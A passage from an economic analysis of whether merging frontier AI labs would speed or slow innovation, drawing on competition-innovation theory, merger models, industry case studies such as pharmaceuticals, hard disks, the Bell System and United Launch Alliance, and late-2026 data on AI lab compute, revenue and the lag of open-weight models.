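Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can set the level of competition themselves. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2014), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues had pairs of people, mostly students in Zurich, play as two firms. In each round, one player could pay for a chance to move up a technological step. A player who was ahead earned 200 points a round, and one who was behind earned nothing. If the players were level, each earned 100 points under "no competition" and nothing under "full competition".

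The first experiment randomly assigned 86 players to start level or one step apart. With full competition, level players chose a chance of success about 10 percentage points higher when the game was likely to last many rounds, and about 6 points higher when it was likely to end soon. Laggards chose a lower chance, by about 6 points in the long game and 11 points in the short one. The model also predicts that competition will discourage laggards less in a long game, because they have more time to catch up and pull ahead. These results support both of the effects that the model predicts for individual firms.

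A second experiment measured innovation overall. It had 118 players, every game lasted 50 rounds, and it added an intermediate degree of competition, in which players who were level earned 50 points each. As competition increased, pairs spent less time level, as predicted, but total innovation did not fall. The leading player in each pair reached step 11.7 on average with no competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition. This doesn't refute the model, which allows for innovation that only rises with competition, but it gives no support to the idea that too much competition slows innovation.

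Other experiments have found different patterns. In one by Dario Sacco and Armin Schmutzler, described by Aghion and colleagues, investment was lowest, not highest, at intermediate competition. Players invested once to lower their costs and then competed to sell similar products, and competition was stronger when the products were more alike. The game lacked the repeated cycle of leading and catching up that makes innovation peak at intermediate competition in the 2005 model.

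### Why a merger to one firm is not on the curve

A merged firm doesn't belong at the curve's left-hand end, which represents perfect collusion, because the colluding firms in the model cooperate only on prices and still compete in research. In the worked example, each firm earns 0.25 while they are level. If one pulls ahead, it earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing. Their combined profit is 0.5 in both cases, so the leader's entire gain is profit taken from its rival.

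If the two firms merged and still earned 0.5 in total, the merged firm would gain nothing from putting one of its halves ahead of the other, so it would do no research. Two colluding firms produce innovation at a rate of 0.785. A merger would therefore cause a sudden drop to zero rather than a small move to the left along the curve.

We shouldn't treat zero as a forecast, because the model isn't built for a single firm. Only the laggard's costs limit the leader's price, so without a separate laggard the price has no limit. The model also fixes customers' total spending, so a better method doesn't raise the industry's revenue. Arrow's monopolist, by contrast, can sell more when its costs fall, so it still has some reason to innovate. The calculation shows only that full collusion between two firms and common ownership of both can lead to very different amounts of research, even if prices are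 the same.

Real cartels are closer to the low-competition end of the curve than mergers are. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a 2020 study by Hyo Kang of prosecuted US cartels, which found that firms innovated more while the cartels were operating than after the government broke them up. Kang attributed this to higher profits, which gave the firms more money for research. But members of a price-fixing cartel can still compete to innovate, so this evidence doesn't carry over to labs that pool their research.

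The British data have the same limitation as the model. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues removed firms that had been through large mergers or acquisitions, so their sample leaves out many of the most relevant cases. They also measured profit margins, which don't reveal the number of firms. Two firms that keep undercutting each other may have much lower margins than ten firms that collude.

They preferred margins to market shares because many British firms sold abroad, so their share of the British market would be a misleading measure of the competition they faced. Counting only American AI labs would be misleading for the same reason if Chinese labs compete for the same customers.

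Some research measures concentration directly. A common measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which is 25 percent for four equal firms and 100 percent for one. Griffith and Van Reenen report that the 2005 result also held with this index. *Competition, Openness and Innovation in China* found an inverted U among Chinese firms, with the most innovation at an index of 15 to 25 percent, equivalent to roughly four to seven equal firms. Merging two of four equal firms would raise the index to 37.5 percent, and merging all four would raise it to 100 percent. If the Chinese estimate applied to AI labs, both mergers would move the industry away from the peak. However, AI development is very different from most of the industries in such data.

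Laboratory experiments have also varied the number of competitors. According to Aghion and colleagues, Mark Isaac and Stanley Reynolds found in 1988 that when a patent race had more players, each player invested less but total investment rose. This finding is more relevant to merging labs than the inverted U is. However, it doesn't account for a possible advantage of merging, which is that it may reduce duplicated work among players trying to make the same discovery.

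### The curve in merger policy

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has used the inverted U to argue against stricter limits on mergers. ITIF's *Increased Market Concentration Does Not Equal Less Innovation* (2025) criticises antitrust officials in the Biden administration for assuming that concentration harms innovation. It cites the 2005 paper as evidence that some market power helps, and concludes that a policy of keeping industries unconcentrated "will not maximize innovation".

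ITIF is right that concentration and competition are different, and that the evidence doesn't show that more firms always means more innovation. But the same distinction weakens ITIF's own argument, because the 2005 curve relates patents to profit margins, so a regulator can't use it to work out how many firms is enough. Even if a regulator could, an industry might be on either side of the peak before a merger, and ITIF doesn't show that the industries regulators worry about are on the side where less competition would increase innovation.

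ITIF's reading of the curve doesn't support merging all the leading labs, either. ITIF says that firms innovate strongly when they have close competitors, even in a concentrated industry, and that a securely protected monopolist does not. On that view, a few strong labs could be better than many weak ones, but a single protected developer would be worse than both.

Supporters of strict merger control can use the curve too. Griffith and Van Reenen reject the idea that it justifies leniency towards firms with market power. They cite an argument by Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist at the European Commission's competition department, that the most controversial mergers usually take place in industries with little competition. Those industries are on the rising side of the curve, so reducing competition further would reduce innovation. Kühn does consider which side of the peak an industry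 is on, but his argument treats a merger as a small reduction in competition between firms that remain separate, which is a reasonable approximation when several rivals are left but not when none are.

*Contestability matters more than concentration* (2025), from the newsletter Economic Forces, makes an argument that doesn't depend on the curve. It draws mainly on Aghion and Howitt's 1992 theory of growth, which builds on Schumpeter's creative destruction. In that theory, what matters is whether a newcomer could displace the leader, so the newsletter's writer would have regulators look for barriers to entry instead of counting firms. The writer admits to disagreeing about policy with Aghion and Howitt, who have blamed very large "superstar" firms for slow productivity growth in the United States.

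This test is more useful for AI than the peak of the curve, and it doesn't necessarily favour mergers. When only a handful of labs can build frontier models, those labs are the most likely to displace one another. Merging them would remove the strongest challengers, even if other firms could still legally enter the market.

If a Chinese lab remained close behind a merged American developer, there would again be two firms, and the 2005 model could apply. The merger's main effect might then be to change the gap between them. If it left them level, both would have a strong reason to pull ahead. If it put the American developer one step ahead, the model predicts that the developer would stop doing research until the Chinese lab caught up. That prediction comes entirely from the assumption that a leader can never be more than one step ahead. A developer that could extend its lead would have a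 reason to continue its research, and Schmutzler finds that competition is more likely to raise research spending by leaders than by laggards.

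## What happens to research when rival innovators merge?

A merged company controls two research teams, unlike the separate firms that the inverted U describes. It can cut one team's budget to protect the other's profits, stop duplicated work, or move people between projects. Economists have modelled mergers directly since 2017, and they disagree about whether mergers speed up or slow down research.

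### Why a merged company might do less research

In *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation*, Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017) modeled several companies trying to discover the same new product. A company that succeeds alone earns all the profit. If a rival also succeeds, the two compete for customers and each earns less. Some of the second company's profit is therefore taken from the first, which economists call business stealing, and a company that owned both labs would gain nothing from that transfer.

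Suppose there are two labs, and each can buy a chance *p* of success at a cost of *p*², so every extra point costs more than the last. A lab that succeeds alone earns 1. If both succeed, each earns 0.25. A separate lab expects a success to be worth 1 − 0.75*p*, where *p* is the other lab's chance. It adds research until the cost of a little more, 2*p*, equals that value:

1 − 0.75*p* = 2*p*, so *p* = 0.364

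At least one lab then succeeds 59.5 percent of the time.

A merged company would sell only one of two identical products, so a second success adds nothing. Each lab's success matters only when the other lab fails, which makes it worth 1 − *p*:

1 − *p* = 2*p*, so *p* = 0.333

The chance of at least one success falls to 55.6 percent, and research spending falls by 16 percent. The owners' combined profit rises from 0.264 to 0.333, so they would want to merge even though the merger makes the discovery less likely. Customers also lose the 13 percent chance of having two competing products.

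When both labs succeed, the merged company earns 1 instead of the 0.5 the separate labs would earn, because the labs no longer compete on price. But it would have earned the same 1 from a single success, so the higher price doesn't reward the extra research.

A fairly small efficiency gain would cancel the slowdown. If merging cut the cost of research by 12.5 percent, to 0.875*p*², the merged company would choose the original *p* of 0.364. Customers would still face a monopoly whenever the research succeeded.

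The original model has more than two companies, so it also covers a merger that leaves out a rival, such as a foreign AI lab. The table adds a third lab to the example, with the assumption that no company profits if three rival companies succeed.

| | Each merging lab's chance of success | Outside lab's chance of success | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate labs | 29.8% | 29.8% | 65.5% |
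| Two merge, one stays outside | 27.5% | 32.2% | 64.4% |
| All three merge | 26.8% | none | 60.8% |

After two of the three labs merge, the outside lab does more research because it can face at most one competitor, and this makes up for most of the loss from the merger. Merging all three labs reduces progress about four times as much as merging two, so on these numbers the loss depends heavily on whether a capable rival stays out of the merger.

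In a model by Federico and colleagues, a merger reduces the industry's total research effort when there are few companies and can raise it when there are many. The dividing line was 30 companies in one of their numerical examples. The model leaves out any profits that companies already earn, so the replacement effect doesn't affect the result. Federico and his co-author Langus worked for the European Commission, and the theory played a major role in the Commission's 2017 decision on the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. The Commission allowed the merger only with conditions meant to protect innovation.

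### Closing one lab

Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, replied that a merged company could close one lab and give the other the whole budget instead of running both at the same level. This would remove the risk of paying for the same discovery twice.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. In the example, a lab with a budget of *R* has a √*R* chance of success, so the first bit of spending in each lab is very productive. Splitting a small budget between two labs therefore gives a better chance of success than spending it all in one. Above a total budget of about 0.69, one lab does better than two. With a prize of 1, the merged company spends only 0.22, so it keeps both labs open and the earlier result stands.

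A larger prize reverses the result. If a lab that succeeds alone earns 3, and each lab earns a quarter of that when both succeed, two separate labs would each have a 71 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 91 percent. The merged company would close one lab and spend 1 on the other, almost exactly what the two separate labs would spend in total, and it would be certain to succeed.

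No real research budget can guarantee success, but Denicolò and Polo argue that nearly the same result can hold when costs rule out certainty. More generally, they argue that a merger is more likely to help when the reward for success is large and when more spending in one place keeps raising the chance of success. It also helps more when rival labs tend to succeed or fail together, since a second lab then adds less protection against the first one failing. All three conditions plausibly hold for training ever larger models by similar methods. They are less plausible for research that needs a new idea, where a lab with different people and habits might succeed after the first has failed.

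Both sides of this argument had connections to merger cases. The consultancy Compass Lexecon and the law firm Baker McKenzie sponsored the project that produced Denicolò and Polo's paper.

### Different products and better products

The two papers assume that successful labs discover identical products. *Mergers and Investments in New Products* (D'Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues, 2026) lets the products differ, so a company with two of them can earn more than a company with one. When two firms merge into a monopoly and keep both labs running, research rises only if a second success adds more to the merged company's profit than a separate firm would earn when both succeed.

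In the two-lab example, a separate firm earns 0.25 in that case. If the second product would add 0.4 to the merged company's profit, the merger raises each lab's chance of success from 36.4 to 38.5 percent and the chance of at least one success to 62.1 percent. Consumers may still be worse off. In the paper's simulations, a merger to monopoly helped them only in a small range of cases, and a merger from three firms to two never did.

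New AI models usually improve on products that people already buy. Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili (2024) study this case in *Mergers and Demand-Enhancing Innovation*. A merger removes the reward for taking the partner's customers, but it may also make an improvement more valuable, because higher prices mean more profit from each new customer. If higher prices reduce sales, though, cutting the cost of serving each customer saves the company less money. For research that only cuts costs, they find a merger reduces investment unless it also brings efficiencies or spillovers.

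Their test for other improvements compares two ratios. If 40 of every 100 customers a lab loses by raising its price go to its merger partner, the price diversion ratio is 40 percent. If 60 of every 100 customers it gains by improving its model come from that partner, the innovation diversion ratio is 60 percent. (Shapiro's innovation diversion ratio measures profit instead of customers.) When the merger saves enough on production to leave prices unchanged at the old level of research, research falls if the innovation ratio is higher than the price ratio, as it is here. If better models mostly attracted people who had never used AI, the innovation ratio would be low and the merger could increase research.

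No one seems to have published these ratios for AI labs, though the labs could estimate them from their own sales records. The *RAND Journal of Economics* published a version of the analysis in March 2026 as *Horizontal Mergers and Incremental Innovation*.

Even good estimates might not settle whether a merger would increase research. A lab whose latest project fails can still sell its older models, and *Mergers and R&D Investment* (Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2026) shows that such fallback profits can make the answer depend on how likely success was before the merger, and so on the cost of research. Sharing also has mixed effects. The paper finds that a merged company does more research when one team's effort makes the other's more productive. But research may fall when both teams can use whatever either discovers, because each has less need to make its own discovery.

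### Moving effort between projects

A merger can change what companies work on even if their research budgets stay the same. *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2019) models firms that each divide a fixed number of scientists between two projects, where the first to complete a project takes all its profits. Every firm puts too many scientists on the more profitable project, because some of the profit it hopes to win there would otherwise go to a rival. It also ignores how assigning fewer scientists to the other project helps its rivals there. A merged company takes both effects into account and moves scientists towards the less profitable project.

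In a simple model, three equal firms divide their scientists between two equally difficult projects, one of which pays twice as much as the other. A firm's chance of winning a project is its effort there divided by 1 plus all firms' combined effort there, where the 1 allows for the possibility that no one succeeds. Separate firms each put 74 percent of their scientists on the better-paying project. If two of them merge, the merged firm puts 69 percent on it and the outsider puts 78 percent. The merger raises the chance that someone completes the lower-paying project from 43.9 to 45.8 percent, while the chance for the better-paying one falls only from 68.9 to 68.3 percent.

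Moraga-González and colleagues find that consumers gain from this shift when firms capture a smaller share of the benefit to society from the less profitable project than from the more profitable one, and lose when the reverse is true. The shift is small in this example, and the outside firm partly undoes it. It also concerns projects that rivals are racing to finish, so it doesn't automatically apply to work that no lab expects to profit from.

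### Races and waiting games

The models so far assume that everyone knows the product is possible. When no one does, a firm may prefer to let a rival pay to find out. Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova (2025), in *The Effect of Mergers on Innovation*, find that a merger can then lead to an earlier breakthrough, because the merged company no longer has the other firm to wait for. It can also expect to keep more of the profits, since it controls whether a close substitute follows, but it may decide not to develop that substitute. They conclude that mergers do more good when the outcome of research is uncertain, and less when the way forward is clear and firms are racing to finish first.

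Katz and Shelanski's *Merger Policy and Innovation* (2005) describes a similar waiting game, in which firms hold back on research because rivals could copy the results. It adds that a joint research venture might solve this problem while letting the firms keep competing for customers.

Das and colleagues use large language models as an example of waiting. Google had much of the necessary technology by 2018 but delayed consumer products, and it didn't release its own chatbot until months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The example can also support keeping labs separate, because Google had a search business to protect and might have delayed ChatGPT as well if it had owned OpenAI. In any case, the frontier labs now know that larger and better-trained models sell, so their situation looks more like a race than a waiting game.

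### Drug companies

Economists have unusually good data on drug development because companies register patents and report their trials in stages. *Mergers and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2025), a survey of the research, describes a study by Justus Haucap, Alexander Rasch and Joel Stiebale of 65 drug company mergers that the European Commission examined between 1991 and 2007. The study compared changes in patent applications at the merging companies with changes at similar companies that did not merge. The merging companies applied for fewer patents three years after the merger, and the gap was wider after four. The decline was concentrated in markets where companies had been innovating most, which are the closest match to frontier AI. Haucap and Stiebale wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that patenting and research spending also fell at rival companies, by more than 20 percent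 within four years, which is the opposite of what the simple model predicts for companies outside the merger.

Carmine Ornaghi studied mergers between the largest drug makers from 1998 to 2004 and also found less research spending and fewer patents afterwards. But companies often merge when their research is already in trouble. Patricia Danzon and colleagues studied the years 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for how likely each company was to merge, based on its earlier characteristics. They found no significant difference in research spending growth between companies that merged and those that didn't.

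Fewer patents may also mean less duplication. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, came closer to separating the two explanations by following more than 16,000 drug projects. Buyers that already had a drug or project overlapping with the one they acquired were about 23 percent less likely to continue developing it than buyers with no overlap. The gap was larger when the buyer faced little competition or its own patent had many years left. The strength of competition should not have mattered much if buyers were only avoiding duplicated work. The paper estimates that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in its sample were "killer acquisitions", made to shut down a future competitor.

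These were mostly purchases of small companies by large ones, unlike a merger between two frontier labs. Still, two labs with competing coding assistants or model families would overlap a lot, and the merged developer would have to decide which products to keep.

All merger studies miss some of the cases that matter most, because regulators block or change the deals that worry them. The studies may therefore understate the harm mergers do to research. Das and colleagues suspect that they overstate it, because researchers can more easily see that a company has dropped a competing product than that a merger has made a novel one possible. In his later book *Innovation Matters* (2020), Gilbert concludes that the studies don't show that mergers generally promote research, but he finds no consistent pattern in the few that use sophisticated methods. He was a senior official at the US Justice Department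 when it challenged General Motors' sale of its truck transmission business to its German rival ZF in 1993, partly to protect innovation.

### Hard disks, screens and processors

Industries with only a few firms left are more like frontier AI. Economists usually study them by estimating firms' costs and customers' preferences from real data, then simulating what would have happened with fewer firms. The results depend on the economic model as well as the data.

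Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake did this for hard disk drives between 1996 and 2016. Lefouili and Madio report that firms' incentive to innovate rose sharply as the market went from one firm to two or three, but much less with a fourth or fifth. Igami and Uetake's results support blocking mergers once three or fewer firms are left. This matches the table above, where the last merger causes most of the harm.

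Two real mergers in 2012 took the same industry from five firms to three. Anna Rita Bennato and colleagues compared what followed with what happened at firms that made flash memory, a competing way to store data. Research spending rose, and patents fell in number but were cited more often by other patents. The mergers seem to have removed wasteful work, but three rivals were still competing afterward.

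Igami and colleagues' study of liquid crystal displays from 2001 to 2011 gives nearly the opposite result for the last step, from two firms to one. They simulated 4,803 possible mergers. About a third of those that left at least two firms raised the incentive to invest, compared with about 95 percent of those that left only one. They measured the incentive by what the firms would gain from investing, and a monopolist can keep more of the gain from any improvement. Almost all the simulated mergers still made society worse off overall.

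Processors for personal computers are another exception. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated that Intel's chips would have improved 4.2 percent faster if its only major rival, AMD, had not existed, but that higher prices would have cost consumers about $12 billion a year. Processors last for years, so even without AMD, Intel would have had to compete with the chips it had already sold, and it could persuade people to upgrade only by making better ones.

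That pressure would be weaker for a merged AI developer, because most of its customers pay by the month or by usage and it can withdraw an old model at any time. Freely downloadable models would provide some of the same pressure, because their users can keep them. The Intel simulation also removes AMD, whereas a merger would give the surviving company its rival's engineers.

Mobile telephone networks, like AI, need very expensive equipment. Christos Genakos and colleagues studied networks in wealthy countries from 2002 to 2014. They estimated that a merger from four equal operators to three would raise customers' bills by about 16 percent and investment per operator by about 19 percent. These figures imply that total investment would fall, because there would be a quarter fewer operators, but their direct estimates of the total were inconclusive. A merged AI developer could likewise have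 a bigger budget than any lab has today while the industry as a whole spent less.

### The Bell System

AT&T dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century. Its Bell System also made the equipment and ran Bell Laboratories, which invented the transistor in 1947, so a monopolist with secure revenue can do outstanding research. Two government interventions help show how the monopoly affected everyone else's research.

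In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, a 2020 paper by Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer, compared these patents with similar ones from other companies. In the five years after the settlement, other companies' citations of AT&T's patents rose about 17 percent relative to the similar patents. The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. AT&T still bought its telecommunications equipment from its own factory, so a competitor with free access to the patents had hardly anyone to sell to.

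In a 2022 paper, Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated that the government's 1984 breakup of the Bell System raised American inventors' patenting in telecommunications by about 19 percent, and that companies with no connection to Bell drove the increase. This is stronger evidence about barriers to entry than about mergers, since Bell had kept out competitors by controlling the network they needed. A merged AI developer might have similar control if it held most of the country's advanced chips, or if the law stopped anyone else from training a frontier model. Publishing its research would then help other industries more than would-be rivals.

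### Merging two rocket makers for national security

The only two US suppliers of an important military technology have merged before. In the 1990s the Air Force helped pay for two new rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V. It expected commercial satellite companies to provide much of the business, but that demand never came. In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed combining their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which began work in December 2006.

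The companies predicted that the venture would save the government $100 million to $150 million a year. The Defense Department wanted to keep both rockets flying so that it could still launch military satellites if one had a fault. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers, alleged in its 2006 complaint that the venture would harm competition, but allowed it after the Defense Department advised that the national security benefits outweighed this harm. The FTC's order required ULA to treat all makers of government satellites fairly and the two parent companies to give other launch providers equal consideration, but these requirements couldn't replace the competition between the two rockets.

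ULA did prove reliable, completing 100 launches by October 2015 without losing a satellite, although a 2007 flight left its cargo in a lower orbit than planned. It is hard to say how much the merger contributed, because both rockets had been flying since 2002 and their only notable shortfall before the merger was on a 2004 test flight of the largest Delta IV.

Launch costs, however, rose. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned in 2011 that the Defense Department was preparing to buy rockets in bulk without enough information about what they should cost. In 2012 the cost per launch rose far enough above the official baseline to count as a "critical" breach under federal law, which requires the Defense Department to justify such a programme or end it. Monopoly was only one possible cause. There were few commercial launches to share the fixed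 costs, and the end of the Space Shuttle programme made some engines more expensive. But without a second bidder, the government could not easily tell how much of the increase was avoidable.

The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket for military launches in May 2015, which let SpaceX compete with ULA for them. In April 2016 SpaceX won a contract to launch a navigation satellite for $82.7 million, which an Air Force general said was about 40 percent less than the government had expected. ULA had not bid. When the Space Force divided up its most demanding launches in April 2025, SpaceX received 28 missions for about $5.9 billion and ULA received 19 for about $5.4 billion. That averages roughly $210 million a mission for SpaceX and $280 million for ULA, though the missions differ in difficulty.

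New technology also came mainly from the entrant. SpaceX landed a booster after an orbital launch in December 2015 and later reused its boosters routinely. ULA kept flying the rocket families it had inherited, announced a replacement, Vulcan, only in April 2015, and first launched it in January 2024. ULA developed Vulcan partly because of competition and partly because Congress had restricted the use of Atlas V's Russian engines after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

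SpaceX was able to enter the launch market because the government had merged its existing suppliers without barring new ones. While the Air Force relied on ULA, NASA was paying SpaceX to develop Falcon 9 and carry cargo to the International Space Station. Forethought's consortium plan would ban training outside the consortium, so no other agency could support a challenger in the same way.

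## How much competition is there in frontier AI now?

In late 2026, three American companies share the lead in frontier AI, and the best Chinese labs are a few months behind. Rivals' ability to challenge a merged developer would depend on how close they are and what holds them back. SpaceX, for example, could challenge ULA because it had capable rockets and a customer willing to pay for them.

### The three leaders

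The lead among frontier AI companies changes often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October. The Chinese columnist She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, described the three companies as taking turns at the top. On November 17, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The lead changes so often that the top three companies are probably weeks rather than months apart, at least in the models that the public can use.

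Sales are less lopsided than they used to be. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft received 69 percent of spending on generative AI, according to Korinek and Vipra (2024) in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Epoch AI (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's share at more than $65 billion, which would make it the larger of the two.

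No lab has a dominant share of compute either. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading American labs were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | Compute (millions of H100s) | 90 percent range | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
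| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The Herfindahl index for these shares is about 22 percent, equivalent to between four and five labs of equal size. Merging the top three would raise it to 58 percent and put 74 percent of the compute in one organisation. The labs' ranking may have changed since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

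Prices for a given level of capability have fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent in the 20 months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, while also improving the model. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that in 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for o3 to read a million tokens (short pieces of text), and then $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. Competition probably explains some of these cuts, but so do better chips and software, which a monopolist would also have had.

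A shortage of compute may now be weakening price competition. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. A lab whose chips are all in use gains little from cutting prices, because it can't serve the extra customers.

### How far behind the followers are

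The closest rivals to the three leaders are mostly Chinese labs that publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. How far they lag depends on what the test measures. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of general capability. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) use two indexes from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested cybersecurity separately.

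| Date | What the test measured | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| June 2026 | General capability | 2 to 3.5 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
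| December 2026 | General capability | 93 days | Raschka |

The lag used to be longer. In December 2024 the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3, only matched a closed model that was nearly ten months old.

The gap between the best open and closed models narrows and widens with each release. In late October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3, according to She Zongming. It scored higher than the month-old GPT-6 Astra, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. But the American labs released new models in November, and by December 4 Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

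Edwards and Emberson warn that such comparisons probably understate the gap, because closed labs don't always release their best models. CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, also found a gap in cybersecurity. It judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out in June, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

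Even so, the followers have become commercial rivals. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### What holds them back

The trailing labs' main disadvantage is that they have less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that many Chinese and open-weight labs have about a tenth as much as the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, and China's chip industry is behind, though some labs rent chips through cloud companies or obtain smuggled ones. Chinese labs also have less money to spend, since China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic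 earn from AI.

A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute has to use it far more efficiently to keep up. It could invent more efficient methods, and scarcity does push researchers to economise. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A follower can also copy the leaders' methods. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Within months of its release, several labs had built their own, sometimes with several times less compute. But the leaders can copy too, especially from labs that publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving theirs during that time.

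Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on many answers from a stronger one, helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI's rough guess is that it can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It doesn't take an enormous amount of data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models.

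Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a partial test of how much followers depend on distillation. Moonshot released it after the American labs had tightened their defences, and She Zongming sees it as evidence that Chinese labs do not rely entirely on distillation. However, Franzen describes it as a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3, so Moonshot may have done some of the important work before the new defences. A leading lab could also protect itself more thoroughly by keeping its best model in-house or selling it only to trusted customers.

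### Is AI a natural monopoly?

In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable AI models tended toward natural monopoly, because these models cost a lot to train and little to run. At the time, GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models.

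Korinek and Vipra's view of the market changed within 14 months. By November 2024, they were describing "fierce competition", and 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the top-ranked and fourth-ranked labs' models would be expected to prefer the top-ranked lab's answer only 57.7 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

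The revised paper still warned that the market could tip towards one company. Spending on frontier training was growing about threefold a year, which reduces the number of labs that a market of a given size can support. So far the market has grown at least as fast. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold by August 2026. That growth can support two expensive labs, but it is weaker evidence that the market can support a third or fourth with no other business to fund it.

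Korinek and Vipra also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best model uses it to build the next one faster and pulls further ahead. Labs now use their models heavily for research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. No lab has pulled far ahead yet, but this feedback loop is the best reason to doubt that the present competition will last, because it could make a small lead permanent even without a merger.

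Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, made a different argument for concentration in 2024. They thought rivals would eventually learn how to build good models, but that large companies would control the complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs in order to profit from an invention. They listed six:

- compute for training
- systems for running models for customers
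- safety procedures
- benchmarks
- private training data
- data from users

They predicted that newcomers would end up building applications on top of a few giants' models.

Ownership of compute is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and Google's share alone is about a quarter. But the owners haven't kept newcomers out. OpenAI and Anthropic have become market leaders while owning very little of the hardware they use, because cloud companies want their business. SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and Google, although both compete with its own AI lab.

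A merger could make Azoulay and colleagues' warning more accurate. Google currently has a reason to rent chips to Anthropic, because Anthropic would otherwise rent from Amazon or Microsoft. A merged developer that included Google would own a quarter of the world's AI compute and could refuse to rent any of it to a challenger.

Azoulay and colleagues also thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" technology giant, and had Meta in mind. Meta has since wavered between open and closed releases, and Chinese labs have taken over much of that role. Amazon now also has an open-weight model, Ergo, but Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

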